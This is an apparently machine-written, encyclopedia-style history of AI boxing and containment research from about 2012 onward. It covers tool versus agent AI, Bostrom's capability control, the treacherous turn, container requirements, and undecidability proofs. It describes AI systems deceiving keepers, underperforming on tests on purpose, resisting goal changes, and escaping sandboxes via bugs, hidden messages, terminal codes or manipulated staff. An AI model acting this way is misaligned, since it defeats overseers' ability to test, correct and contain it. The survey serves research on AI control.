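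His point about AIXI is sound but applies to only one formalism. The exchange about explanations applies more widely. If the tool prints its plans by a fixed method, nothing selects the words for their effect on the reader, so Karnofsky was right to expect no deliberate manipulation. But the most valuable plans may then be unreadable, and people would have to ask the right questions to find a harmful side effect. A search through an enormous number of plans is also likely to find some that score well but are bad in ways the goal does not cover. If the tool instead adapts its explanation to the reader, it has to predict which words will produce which beliefs, and Yudkowsky's objection fully applies.

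Yudkowsky's case was weaker as an argument against trying to build the tool. Seeing a flawed plan before anyone acts on it is better than seeing it afterwards, and his examples show that human review can fail, but not that it is worthless. He said that the tool might be the best design. He mainly argued that the idea was not obvious enough for the Institute to have been negligent in not discussing it, and that building the tool would take the same specialists as building a friendly AI.

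### Why tools might become agents

Karnofsky had treated the tool as the normal form of software. Yudkowsky pointed out that people notice the programs that ask them for decisions and overlook the many that don't. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In most cases, he argued, asking a person takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

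Gwern Branwen, who had commented as gwern on Chalmers's virtual worlds, turned this observation into a general argument in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents are worth more than tools, because a person who has to read and approve each suggestion slows the system down and may make its decisions worse. He also argued that agents will become more intelligent, because learning involves choices, such as which data to study, which experiment to run, how long to think about a problem and when to consult another program. A system that can make these choices and learn from the results will improve faster than one that waits for people to make them. Developers who start with a tool therefore have a reason to gradually give it more freedom.

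Karnofsky's proposal already contained part of this process, since he expected people to automate more steps as tests made them confident that those steps were safe. Branwen thought they would also do it because rivals had, whether or not the tests were finished.

Branwen's argument is a prediction about what people will build, so it doesn't address Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer. The prediction is stronger where decisions are frequent and low-stakes than where they are rare and high-stakes. A hospital choosing between two operations loses little by having a surgeon read the recommendation first. The law can also require a person to decide, and Karnofsky thought that people might need security measures to stop others from launching unsafe agents.

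Later language models partly supported both sides. They acquired very general abilities while only answering prompts, which fits Karnofsky's picture better than the idea that general intelligence must come with goals of its own. Developers then connected these models to browsers and other software and let them carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, as Branwen had predicted.

A person who takes one minute to review each suggestion needs nearly 17 hours to review a thousand. If the tool produces a thousand an hour, people have to discard most of its suggestions or approve them unread, and a tool whose suggestions people approve unread is in practice an agent. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had thought a lot about what exactly people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress on stating it precisely.

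## How boxing came to be called a temporary measure, 2012–2015

When Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued about tool AI in 2012, proposals for controlling advanced AI were scattered across philosophy journals, conference papers and websites. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected them in a survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it as a technical report in July 2013 because, at 60 pages with more than 250 references, it was too long for a journal. *Physica Scripta* nevertheless printed a version at the end of 2014, a few months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. The survey and Bostrom's book both treated boxing as a way to gain time, and together they gave most of the reasons people still cite for not relying on it.

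### What the survey called a consensus

Much as Chalmers had, Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the technical proposals into internal and external constraints, and counted confinement as external. They wrote that the consensus seemed to be that external constraints "might buy time when dealing with less advanced AGIs" but were useless against truly superintelligent ones.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cited six works for this consensus, including the 2012 oracle paper, Chalmers's article on the singularity, one work by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and two by Yudkowsky. Six works are a small basis for a consensus, and the writers were not independent of one another. Bostrom, a co-author of the oracle paper, thanked Armstrong, Chalmers, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence* for extensive discussions. Sotala and Yampolskiy also reported that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat,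 so the agreement they described was among a small group of people who did.

The word "useless" is also stronger than the claims in some of the works they cited. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had wanted keepers always to use physical security, and objected only that it would not be enough. Yampolskiy himself had written in 2012 that nobody had proved a superintelligence could not be confined. Their shared view was that a box would not be sufficient on its own.

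Sotala and Yampolskiy still valued confinement as a first line of defence. They imagined a project that creates an AGI unexpectedly, having had no reason to invest heavily in security. The AGI might still be limited enough for a simple box to hold it. They therefore suggested developing cheap, easy-to-use, off-the-shelf confinement software that such a team would be more likely to install.

Sotala and Yampolskiy worried that confinement software might give people a false sense of security, because a team could run an elementary confinement procedure and feel that it had done its duty. A box added to a finished AGI is much less reliable than one planned from the start, and they thought it risky to rely on confinement alone even with a planned box. They described themselves as "somewhat cautious" in recommending the work.

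Whether the software would do more good than harm depends on what its users would otherwise have done. The unprepared team in the example would have had no protection, so the software could hardly leave it worse off. A more careful team might install the software and cancel a better safeguard. Nobody had any evidence on how common each case would be.

### Bostrom's four kinds of capability control

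Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that Bostrom's book appeared after they wrote their survey, too late for them to take it into account. Bostrom approached the subject through what economists call the principal–agent problem, which arises when one person acts for another and the two may want different things. The sponsor of an AI project has this problem with its programmers, and can address it with background checks, independent auditors and careful records of every change to the software. Bostrom argued that the project then has a similar problem with the superintelligence it builds, and that solving it requires new techniques. He called this the control problem. His methods of capability control were boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

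Bostrom thought physical boxing was easy to implement, worked with many kinds of AI, including those designed without safety in mind, and could be combined with most other methods. He thought it might fail but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. Its main drawback is that it makes the AI less useful. Like Sotala and Yampolskiy, he worried about a false sense of security, which he thought people could avoid by treating physical confinement as "icing on the cake rather than the main substance of our precautions". He was cautious partly because a computer without robotic arms might still transmit radio signals by moving the electrons in its circuits. A Faraday cage blocks these signals, but he asked how many equally subtle weaknesses people had not yet noticed.

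Incentive methods leave the AI able to do harm but try to make cooperation more rewarding. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide that an online reading group used in December 2014, summarised the main versions. The AI might live, as people do, among others that punish bad behaviour. Its keepers might reward it with cryptographic tokens that it cannot forge. They might also make it discount future rewards steeply, as Armstrong had suggested for oracles. In what Bostrom called anthropic capture, the AI suspects it is living in a simulation and behaves as it thinks the simulators would reward.

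Rewards work only while the keepers control them. An AI that cares about its reward has a reason to seize the source, and Bostrom argued that it would not stop there, because it could always use more resources to protect the supply against some remote future interruption. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly thought that an AGI trained by rewards would be safe only as long as people could stop it from getting them in other ways. Rewards therefore can't replace the box, because something has to keep the AI from seizing them.

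Stunting means limiting the AI's mind, for example by running it on slow hardware or withholding information. Bostrom thought it hard to find a level of stunting that leaves the AI useful but unable to improve itself beyond its keepers' control. One member of the reading group proposed keeping an AI ignorant of programming, computers, weapons and genetics, so that if it escaped onto the internet it would not know how to break into anything and might need weeks to learn. Another doubted that this was possible, since understanding structured languages is probably part of general intelligence. An AI without that knowledge would also be no help with software, one of the main uses of today's systems.

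A tripwire shuts the system down if it crosses a boundary. Keepers can monitor its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking, preferably without its knowledge, and can add bait like the honey-pots in the oracle paper. Unlike the other methods, tripwires are meant to alert the keepers when a box or an incentive has stopped working.

Another member of the reading group asked what was wrong with a built-in stopping point. The AI would halt and await instructions once it was 99.95% sure that it had improved whatever it was working on by at least 1%, and its programmers could check the direction before it did any great damage. Bostrom had discussed a similar idea, an AI that accepts the first plan it judges 95% likely to succeed. He objected that this plan might not seem sensible to people. If the AI first thought of doing everything possible to maximise its chance of success, that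 plan would also pass the 95% threshold, and the AI would have no reason to look for a less extreme one. Frequent stops help when harm builds up gradually, but not when a single step can do most of it.

Engineers had reason to find this list less discouraging than Bostrom did. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) examined it using requirements engineering, the discipline of working out exactly what a system must do. It concluded that existing theory and practice would most likely be sufficient for capability control, but that motivation selection would be much harder. An engineer can write "no network connection" into a specification and check that the finished system complies. But a system that meets every requirement might still fail to hold a superintelligence, since the requirements cover only the weaknesses that somebody has thought of.

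### The treacherous turn

Engineers build trust in most technologies by testing them in a laboratory, introducing them gradually and stopping if something goes wrong. The obvious plan for AI is to watch a system in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and release it once it has behaved well for long enough. Chalmers's proposal to open his virtual worlds in stages was a plan of this kind.

Bostrom argued that watching how an AI behaves in a box is not a reliable test of its safety if the system can plan strategically. A clever enough unfriendly AI will behave like a friendly one because it wants its keepers to let it out. It will show its real goals only once it is too strong to stop, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

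He applied the same reasoning to tests of ability. If keepers slow down or stop a project when the AI becomes too capable, an unfriendly AI has a reason to report less progress than it has made and to deliberately fail the harder tests. The programmers might secretly read its code and monitor its internal workings, but an AI that suspected this could adjust its thinking as well.

The better an AI can deceive its keepers, the less they learn from testing it in a box. Suppose they think an AI is equally likely to have good or bad goals. An AI with good goals always behaves well in the box, and one with bad goals does so with probability d. If the AI behaves well, the chance that its goals are bad is d/(1 + d). For a weak system that can rarely hide anything, d might be 0.1, and the chance falls from 50% to about 9%. If d is 0.9, it falls only to about 47%. If d is 1, it stays at 50% and the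 keepers learn nothing about the AI's goals.

The best reply to Bostrom is that d does not start at 1. To hide bad goals, a system has to know that people are watching, understand what they want to see and behave that way without a slip. A system that is only beginning to acquire these abilities will probably make mistakes, so tests of early systems could catch bad goals before the AI learns to conceal them. Keepers could also use tests only to reject systems and never as sufficient grounds for release. Bostrom's argument defeats the plan of releasing an AI because it behaved well, but bad behavior is still a reason to reject one.

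Even an escape attempt would not prove that an AI's goals were bad. Bostrom pointed out that many friendly AIs might also make escape plans, because an AI that wanted to help people might think it a mistake to let them switch it off or build another AI that could turn out hostile. The keepers would still have good reason to shut it down, since they could not tell whether it meant well, and it might be wrong even if it did.

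Good behaviour can also mislead without any deception. Sotala and Yampolskiy shared Armstrong's worry that a system trained by rewards may pass its tests and still behave differently in real use. This failure requires less intelligence than the treacherous turn. More varied tests would help against it, but a deliberately deceptive AI would try to pass those too.

Some readers thought people could correct an AI that went wrong. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who called this an engineering problem. If AIs made decisions that people regretted, people would change the algorithms. He could not see what an AI would gain from making itself unalterable. Bostrom's book offers an answer. An AI is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop people from changing them. Kelly's method works for mistakes that people notice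 while they can still change the AI, but in a treacherous turn they would notice too late.

The science writer Brian Clegg, like Pigliucci before him, wanted people to think more about pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplied the AI. This is a strong point if the AI is in one building. But a member of the reading group said that once a hostile AI had spread, people might have to switch off every computer and network for days and throw away hardware worth billions, and millions might die in the depression that followed. Clegg's remedy therefore supports boxing, because it avoids such damage only while the AI remains in one place.

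### Rivals who do not use a box

Even a perfect box would not restrain other AIs. *Superintelligence 13* pointed out that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, and that someone less careful could then build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the controlled one. The guide compared these methods to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for a better solution.

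Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it unlikely that every developer would use a box, because a confined AI is less useful to its owners than a free one. Besides the trading programs that Yudkowsky had mentioned, they pointed to the US military, which wanted to move its human operators from being "in the loop", where a person orders each attack, to being "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. In some missile defence systems, the operator had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. When an opponent uses faster systems, the other side has little choice but to do the same.

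This can happen even when rivals aren't reckless. According to the survey, the economist James Miller argued that developers take greater risks as their number grows, because each reasons that somebody else may take a risk first if it does not. Bostrom noted that projects with tight budgets, or in a close winner-takes-all race, may economise even on ordinary safeguards against their own staff. A political scientist in the reading group complained that the other members kept writing "we", as if all designers would behave alike. Even a single country has several security agencies that keep secrets from one another and compete for money and prestige.

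The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will run a dangerous AI without a box. If each has a 5% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others, the chance that it happens within five years is about 23% with one developer and about 92% with ten. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows why better boxes help little if only some developers use them.

*Superintelligence 13* also suggested in reply that a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free one with the right goals, if people dealt with it in the right way, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation. Karnofsky had made a bolder version of this suggestion, in which the first team to build a tool-like oracle would use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI. Chalmers's objection to Goertzel's AI Nanny applies here, since a project that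 takes on extra safety work may find that a more capable ordinary AI already exists. Karnofsky's plan needs a lead over competitors longer than the delay from safety work, and it gives one team enormous power over everybody else.

Governments could also act. Sotala and Yampolskiy called an arms race one of the worst possible scenarios and supported regulation, but admitted that they did not know which kind would work best. They mentioned a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman in which machine intelligences inspect a country's facilities for treaty violations and can report nothing else. A government might admit such an inspector where it would refuse a foreign official, because the machine could not reveal the government's other secrets. This is close to Lampson's original problem, in which a customer needs a program to work on private data without passing it on. Here, confinement would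 help to solve the problem of competition. The inspector would have to be trustworthy, and both sides would have to believe that it was.

Competition is a problem for almost any precaution, including giving an AI good goals, which takes time that a careless rival does not spend. Boxing is at a particular disadvantage because it limits the AI for as long as the AI stays in the box. An AI with the right goals can act freely at full ability once it is built, and might even help defend people against a dangerous one. The cheap confinement software that Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested would reduce the cost of building a box, but the AI inside would still be limited.

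### Opening the box

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom opens his chapter on how a machine could acquire values by describing capability control as a temporary measure that can support other methods. He argues that unless people mean to restrain a superintelligence forever, they will need to give it values that make it safe to let it act. On this view, boxing can only postpone the deadline for that work.

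Sotala and Yampolskiy reached the same conclusion about oracles. They thought people could turn an oracle into a free agent fairly easily and that many would want to. Some of the motives they listed have nothing to do with business or war. A person close to death might release a dangerous AI for even a small chance that it would save them. Some designers might want to free an advanced mind on moral or aesthetic grounds.

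An oracle can also gain control without anyone releasing it. Sotala and Yampolskiy described APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust such a program, they may follow its recommendations routinely and find them hard to challenge, until the program in effect makes the clinical decisions. Officials also have a reason to obey, since following the recommended procedure can protect them from blame for the result. Soldiers with robots that pointed out hostile snipers could likewise come to fire wherever the robot pointed, and giving the robot its own gun would then change little.

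If the box is going to be opened somehow, the AI's goals have to be safe even when it can use all its abilities, and Bostrom tried to show that modest goals are not enough. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible would keep seeking more material, but an AI told to make exactly one million could also cause a disaster. After making them, it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly or that every clip met the specification, so it could always raise its chance of success slightly by counting again or by building more computers to check its reasoning. The argument assumes that the AI maximises its chance of success and that further checking has no downside for it. Bostrom allowed that a goal that also penalised large effects on the world might avoid the problem.

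The strongest case for boxing in spite of this is that it may give people time to get the AI's goals right. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that keepers can alter an AGI's memory from outside as long as it remains confined or cooperative. They can study it, change it and try again, which would be impossible with a superintelligence already at large. They also never have to release the AI they started with, and could instead use it to make a different AI with better goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building highly constrained systems and using them to solve problems in the design of more intelligent but still safe successors.

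That plan depends on people learning enough from weak systems before stronger ones appear. Bostrom argued that people must have a method of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent, and that it must work in the first such system, because a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would not let them try again. I. J. Good had also warned that a superhuman machine might find ways to prevent its keepers from resetting it, including by manipulating them. A box is therefore most useful for correcting an AI that is still too weak to resist. If intelligence increases over decades, that period could be long enough to matter, but if it increases within days, the keepers would have almost no time to learn anything.

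Some harm could occur even if nobody opened the box. To understand human psychology, a superintelligence might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were conscious, experiment on them and delete them. Bostrom called this mind crime, and suggested that it could have far more victims than any genocide in history. He noted that an AI might also threaten to mistreat such minds to blackmail people outside. Christiano had already faced a similar objection to his encrypted box. The concern depends on the disputed assumption that a simulated mind can be conscious, but if it can, confining the AI would protect only the people outside.

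### Did the early papers ask only whether the box would hold?

In a later online discussion of oracles, one participant complained that the papers on boxing had considered only whether containment was feasible, which could leave readers thinking that a secure box would be enough. The complaint covered papers by Chalmers in 2010, by Yampolskiy and by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2012, and *The AGI Containment Problem* from 2016. Another participant replied that everybody who had done useful work on oracles already knew that disaster would follow if several organisations had one for long. They said the real question was whether somebody who had the only oracle for six months could use that time to save the world, and that researchers avoided saying so in public because it sounded like a request to let them run everything.

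The complaint is wrong about some of the literature. The 2012 oracle paper discusses races between developers. In his reply to the symposium that year, Chalmers argued that somebody would probably build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and gave this as a reason for eventually releasing a benign one. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey discussed competition and the pressure to release oracles at some length. It also reported Karnofsky's idea of using an early lead to prevent other AGIs, so that idea was public too.

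But the complaint is fair about emphasis. The oracle paper's conclusion weighs the physical, informational and motivational methods and recommends exploring the oracle model without discussing rivals again. *The AGI Containment Problem* mentions competitors mainly as a reason to make containers less burdensome, which still suggests that a good enough container would solve the problem. Summaries of the debate kept the same focus. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reported that research had largely found that agents more intelligent than their makers are difficult, if not impossible, to control. It used Vinge's example of the prisoner to explain the difficulty with boxing.

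This focus made boxing look easier to defend than it was. Someone who believed that a superintelligence could not talk its way out, or that its keepers could refuse to talk to it, had an answer to Vinge. That person would still have needed a way to deal with competitors who did not box their AI, and a plan for when the keepers wanted to open the box.

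## Containers for testing and a proof about containment, 2016–2021

By 2015 most people who wrote about boxing saw it as a way to buy time. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, a conference paper of July 2016, James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy asked how researchers could use that time to test new systems, and left aside how to hold a superintelligence permanently. They wanted a container, meaning software and hardware in which researchers could safely run an AGI of unknown abilities and motives and trust the test results. In the same month Manuel Alfonseca, a computer scientist in Madrid, and five co-authors released a proof that containment is impossible in principle. They meant something different by "containment", and their proof doesn't rule out the kind of container Babcock wanted.

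### A game player that leaves its game

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expected the first AGIs to be experimental systems with bugs. One might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for a narrower task, and its makers would be running it without special precautions. The three researchers thought relying on the power switch was a mistake, because a system that understood its situation could look for ways around it.

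Their example is an AGI that learns to play a Super Mario game and whose only aim is a high score. It starts by running and jumping, then explores everything else the game allows, including what people would call bugs. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game. An AGI that did the same could set its score to 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion, the highest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field. But the software that reports the score to the AGI may store it in a wider field. If that field has eight bytes, the AGI could get a score about four billion times higher by breaking out of the simulated console into the computer that runs it. After two escapes that each brought an enormous reward, the AGI would be running code on a server, where it might discover people, the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

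The last step is the least convincing. A system that pursues only its own score has no reason to raise scores elsewhere, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy allowed that the outcome might be harmless. The earlier steps are more plausible because they require no ill will or knowledge of the outside world, only a system that keeps trying whatever raises its score. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that in July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI left an isolated environment through its one component with limited internet access.

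An AGI that knows about its tests would probably want to pass them even if it lacks the property they are meant to detect. It would probably also want to take control of the test environment if it could. Weaknesses in the surrounding software would make both easier. A test of whether an AGI is safe to test may therefore be unsafe itself.

### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* lists six requirements:

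- Block unintended channels. Besides internet access, these include radio interference, deleted files that the AGI could recover from a disk, and any storage that survives from one test to the next.
- Protect log files and debugging information. The AGI should neither control these records nor know about them, so that a programmer who inspects it sees the computation it is really performing.
- Support tripwires that the AGI can't remove or examine in detail.
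- Make runs reproducible. Given the same inputs and the same random seed, the AGI should do the same thing, so that researchers can replay a suspicious run with extra instruments attached.
- Allow a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- Isolate tests from one another when several run at once or on the same machine.

Lampson's 1973 rules were meant only to stop leaks, so they have no equivalent of the requirements on logs, tripwires and reproducible runs, which protect the evidence from tests. An air gap doesn't protect that evidence, since an AGI with no network connection could still falsify its test records or tamper with the hardware. A genuine record doesn't solve Bostrom's problem of the treacherous turn, because an AGI that behaves well only while people are watching leaves an accurate log of good behaviour. The record does, though, let researchers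 examine what the AGI computed as well as what it did.

In slides for a talk on *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock gave examples of why the requirements are hard to meet. Displaying text can be dangerous, because many terminal programs obey hidden codes that move the cursor or change colours. In one such program, text could set the window's title and then make the terminal type that title as a command, so a researcher could run an AGI's code by reading its output. Resetting a machine is also difficult, because one known piece of malware reprograms the controller inside a hard disk, which then adds code to programs as the computer reads them. Babcock also doubted that developers would work behind an air gap. He expected them to run AGI experiments on networked computers to get their work done, with routers restricting where messages could come from and go to.

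Every available tool had known weaknesses. Some programming languages prevent the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit, but programs in those languages usually call libraries written in less safe ones. An attacker can also corrupt memory through the hardware, by reading two rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the row between them. People kept finding flaws in virtual machines and operating system sandboxes. Graphics processors, which run most large AI systems, worked badly with virtual machines. Babcock quoted a former driver developer who said a graphics driver has millions of lines of code.

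Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy therefore proposed defence in depth, a computer security term for using several overlapping protections. The AGI can attack an outer layer only after breaking through the inner ones, and detectors in the outer layers monitor for break-in attempts so that developers can shut the system down. Suppose an AGI has to break through four layers, and each break-in has an even chance of setting off an alarm. If the alarms work independently, the AGI gets out unnoticed one time in sixteen.

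The layers help less when an attack bypasses them. An AGI that tricks a researcher, or hides an attack in a picture that the researcher opens on another computer, doesn't need to defeat the virtual machine. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy considered these routes more critical to defend than others because they reduce the number of layers the AGI has to get through.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

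Yampolskiy had himself proposed one of the methods that *The AGI Containment Problem* called too burdensome for competitive projects. The earlier work assumed an opponent of unlimited ability and accepted almost any cost to hold it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy still regarded those methods as a "gold standard" and wanted more research on them. But they knew of no work on what a team with rivals and a deadline could realistically use, so they graded methods by cost. A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, gave examples of each grade:

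| Grade | Cost to the developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, independent real-time supervision, specialised hardware |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | A few yes-or-no questions, homomorphic encryption, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

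Some researchers thought light containment was enough for the AI research of 2016 and that developers were unlikely to accept more. They doubted that light containment would hold a system able to improve itself.

Under this grading, developers have to choose a grade before they know how capable the system is, which is what the test is meant to find out. A team that expects a modest result will choose light containment, and that team is the most likely to be surprised. Babcock and colleagues offered a partial answer: light containment only has to hold until the team notices its breakthrough and can move to something stronger. This works if abilities grow slowly enough for people to notice in time. It also revives Sotala and Yampolskiy's suggestion of cheap, ready-made confinement software, with the same worry that a team might feel safer than it is.

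### What the 2017 guidelines added

Babcock and colleagues now stated outright that containment was "not a long-term solution". They wanted to use it while building AGIs with better properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. A system with value learning works out what people value and promotes it. A corrigible system helps its developers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. An AGI with both would not need a container, but experience with software suggested that developers were very unlikely to get them right on the first attempt.

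They also divided the problem into seven parts: modelling the threat, trading security against convenience, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation, meaning that one failure should not bring down the whole system. For the threat model they matched a list of abilities from Bostrom to escape routes. An AGI good at planning and hacking might use flaws in the software, one good at technology might find unexpected physical channels, and one good at manipulation might target the staff.

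"The AGI Containment Problem" (2016) reports that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product it examined in a public database of security flaws had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, a rate that suggested many more remained. The paper argues that people could probably fix all the flaws that people can find, but that there is no reason to think the products would then stop an AGI more intelligent than people. This is a good reason to combine several products, though a sufficiently capable AGI might find a flaw in each.

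Information needs more care in an AGI laboratory than in most places because it is hard to say what is sensitive. Books on psychology or salesmanship could help an AGI manipulate people, manuals for its own hardware could help it break out, and a novel teaches something about human behaviour. Babcock and colleagues thought secrecy was a more reasonable defence here than in ordinary security, because researchers control everything the AGI learns from. They admitted that secrecy conflicts with value learning, since an AGI can't learn what people value without learning things that would help it manipulate them.

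They separated tripwires into two kinds. A semantic tripwire reacts to what the AGI is thinking, such as a plan to deceive its developers, and nobody could design one before knowing how AGIs would represent their thoughts. A technical tripwire reacts to events such as the AGI altering its own code, and engineers could start work on these immediately. Either kind can fail if developers who have seen several false alarms ignore the next one or disable the tripwire.

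An alarm may also have to withhold the details of what set it off, because the AGI could use them to send its keepers a message. The guidelines extend this concern to people who never talk to the AGI. The AGI might shape a graph of its power consumption into a message, or get an untrained person to plug in a cable without understanding why that matters. But few people need to deal with the AGI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully.

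Babcock and colleagues described how to assemble a prototype from existing products but reported no results from one. They gave engineers a specification and a list of things to investigate, but did not establish how well light or medium containment would hold against a capable system.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca's proof rests on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s about whether computer programs finish or run for ever. A program that counts down from ten finishes, and one that keeps adding one to a number never does. For some programs, nobody knows. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not settled, states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A short program could check these numbers in order and stop at the first exception, so it will run for ever if the conjecture is true. Watching a program run can show that it stops, but cannot show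 that it never will.

Turing asked whether a general method could always determine correctly whether any given program will stop on any given input. Suppose somebody has written such a checker. Somebody else can then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no checker can be right about every program. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

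### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied this to an imagined safety checker that could always say correctly whether running any given program on a given input would harm people. They defined containment as using the checker's answers to stop harmful programs and allow all others.

They then described a program that runs any given computation and, if it finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people. The computation itself is harmless, so the program does harm exactly when the computation stops. Checking the program with a perfect safety checker would therefore show whether the computation stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every computation, so a perfect safety checker cannot exist. If the computation is a search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, the checker would have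 to settle the conjecture.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends its argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program that any computer can run, and that the machine's language contains at least one instruction that harms people. It concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no procedure can sort all programs perfectly into harmful and harmless. Their proof does not show that a sufficiently clever program can escape a box of the kind Lampson or Chalmers had in mind. A computer that is never switched on does no harm, but it fails the paper's definition of containment because it also stops every harmless program. A virtual machine that blocks all network connections fails too, because it makes no prediction about the program inside.

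Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) softened their wording between the two versions of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. In the 2016 abstract they called "such containment" impossible in principle, but in the journal version of January 2021 they wrote "total containment" instead. They also added a passage about approximate methods, in which they expected that people would at best have to live with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

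Alfonseca and colleagues didn't claim that undecidability makes ordinary software dangerous. People run billions of programs without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that none will. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it was not obvious that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Alfonseca went further in an email to the technology site Motherboard, writing that if superintelligent AI were possible, nobody could feasibly ensure it would never harm people. That is a reasonable opinion about very capable systems, but the theorem alone doesn't support it.

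Others have stated the result more boldly. The Max Planck Society reported in a press release about the research, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that nobody can build an algorithm that simulates the AI and halts it if its behaviour would be harmful. In a later paper on AI containment, Sawsan Haider listed the halting problem among several theories that "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment".

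### All programs and one program

The theorem concerns a checker that has to be right about every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, made this its main objection. Individual programs can still be checked. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have proved that particular pieces of software, including an operating system, work as intended.

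An operating system can run any program people give it, which is the same ability that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed in a superintelligence. Engineers can still prove that an operating system follows its own rules whatever those programs do, without having to predict them. People confining an AI could try to prove the same about its container.

CSER also argued that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. This reply is less convincing now because developers let AI agents write and run programs. Such an agent can still be safe in a good container, but its makers can't assume that it will never write a strange program. Alfonseca and colleagues thought formal verification, the technique of proving software correct, worked only for restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, whereas a machine meant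 to help with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the world. This is a serious difficulty for proving that the AI itself is harmless, but it matters less for proving that a container will not open a network connection.

Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard such questions become even for tiny programs. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among programs of its size. The best one known with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 others of that size ever stop. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

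A proof was necessary there because tests could not have been enough. Kang and Kim explained that one working attack is enough to show that a program has an exploitable flaw, but showing that it has none requires covering every possible attack, which no list of passed tests does. The symbol Π₁ in their title stands for statements of this second kind, which make a claim about every case. They also proved that a system that searches for attacks up to some fixed limit and then declares the program safe will be wrong about infinitely many programs, however good its guesses are. The red-team exercises that Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy recommended, in which a security expert takes the AGI's place and tries to get out, can therefore find holes in a container but can't certify that it is secure.

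### Blocking whatever lacks a proof

A keeper can run only the programs that have a proof of safety and refuse the rest, including many harmless ones, without having to classify every program. If the proofs are sound and cover the right property, the errors that Alfonseca and colleagues thought unavoidable can all be such refusals.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved that any reliable set of rules for deciding which programs may run must reject some safe ones. In his model, a gatekeeper applies the rules to programs written by an AI assistant, and one forbidden act, opening a safe, stands for harm. He also showed how to write a safe program that the gatekeeper must reject. The program searches for a proof, acceptable under the rules, that it will never open the safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. Reliable rules can never accept such a proof,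 because the program would then open the safe. The program therefore searches for ever without doing harm, and the gatekeeper has to refuse it.

Nobody needs that program, so refusing it does no harm. How many useful programs are refused depends on the rules. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language, and his methods proved 98.2% of them safe without a mistake. On another set of small models, a crude rule that rejected any model containing the forbidden act accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Real software is vastly larger, and he cautioned that such figures give no estimate for deployed AI agents.

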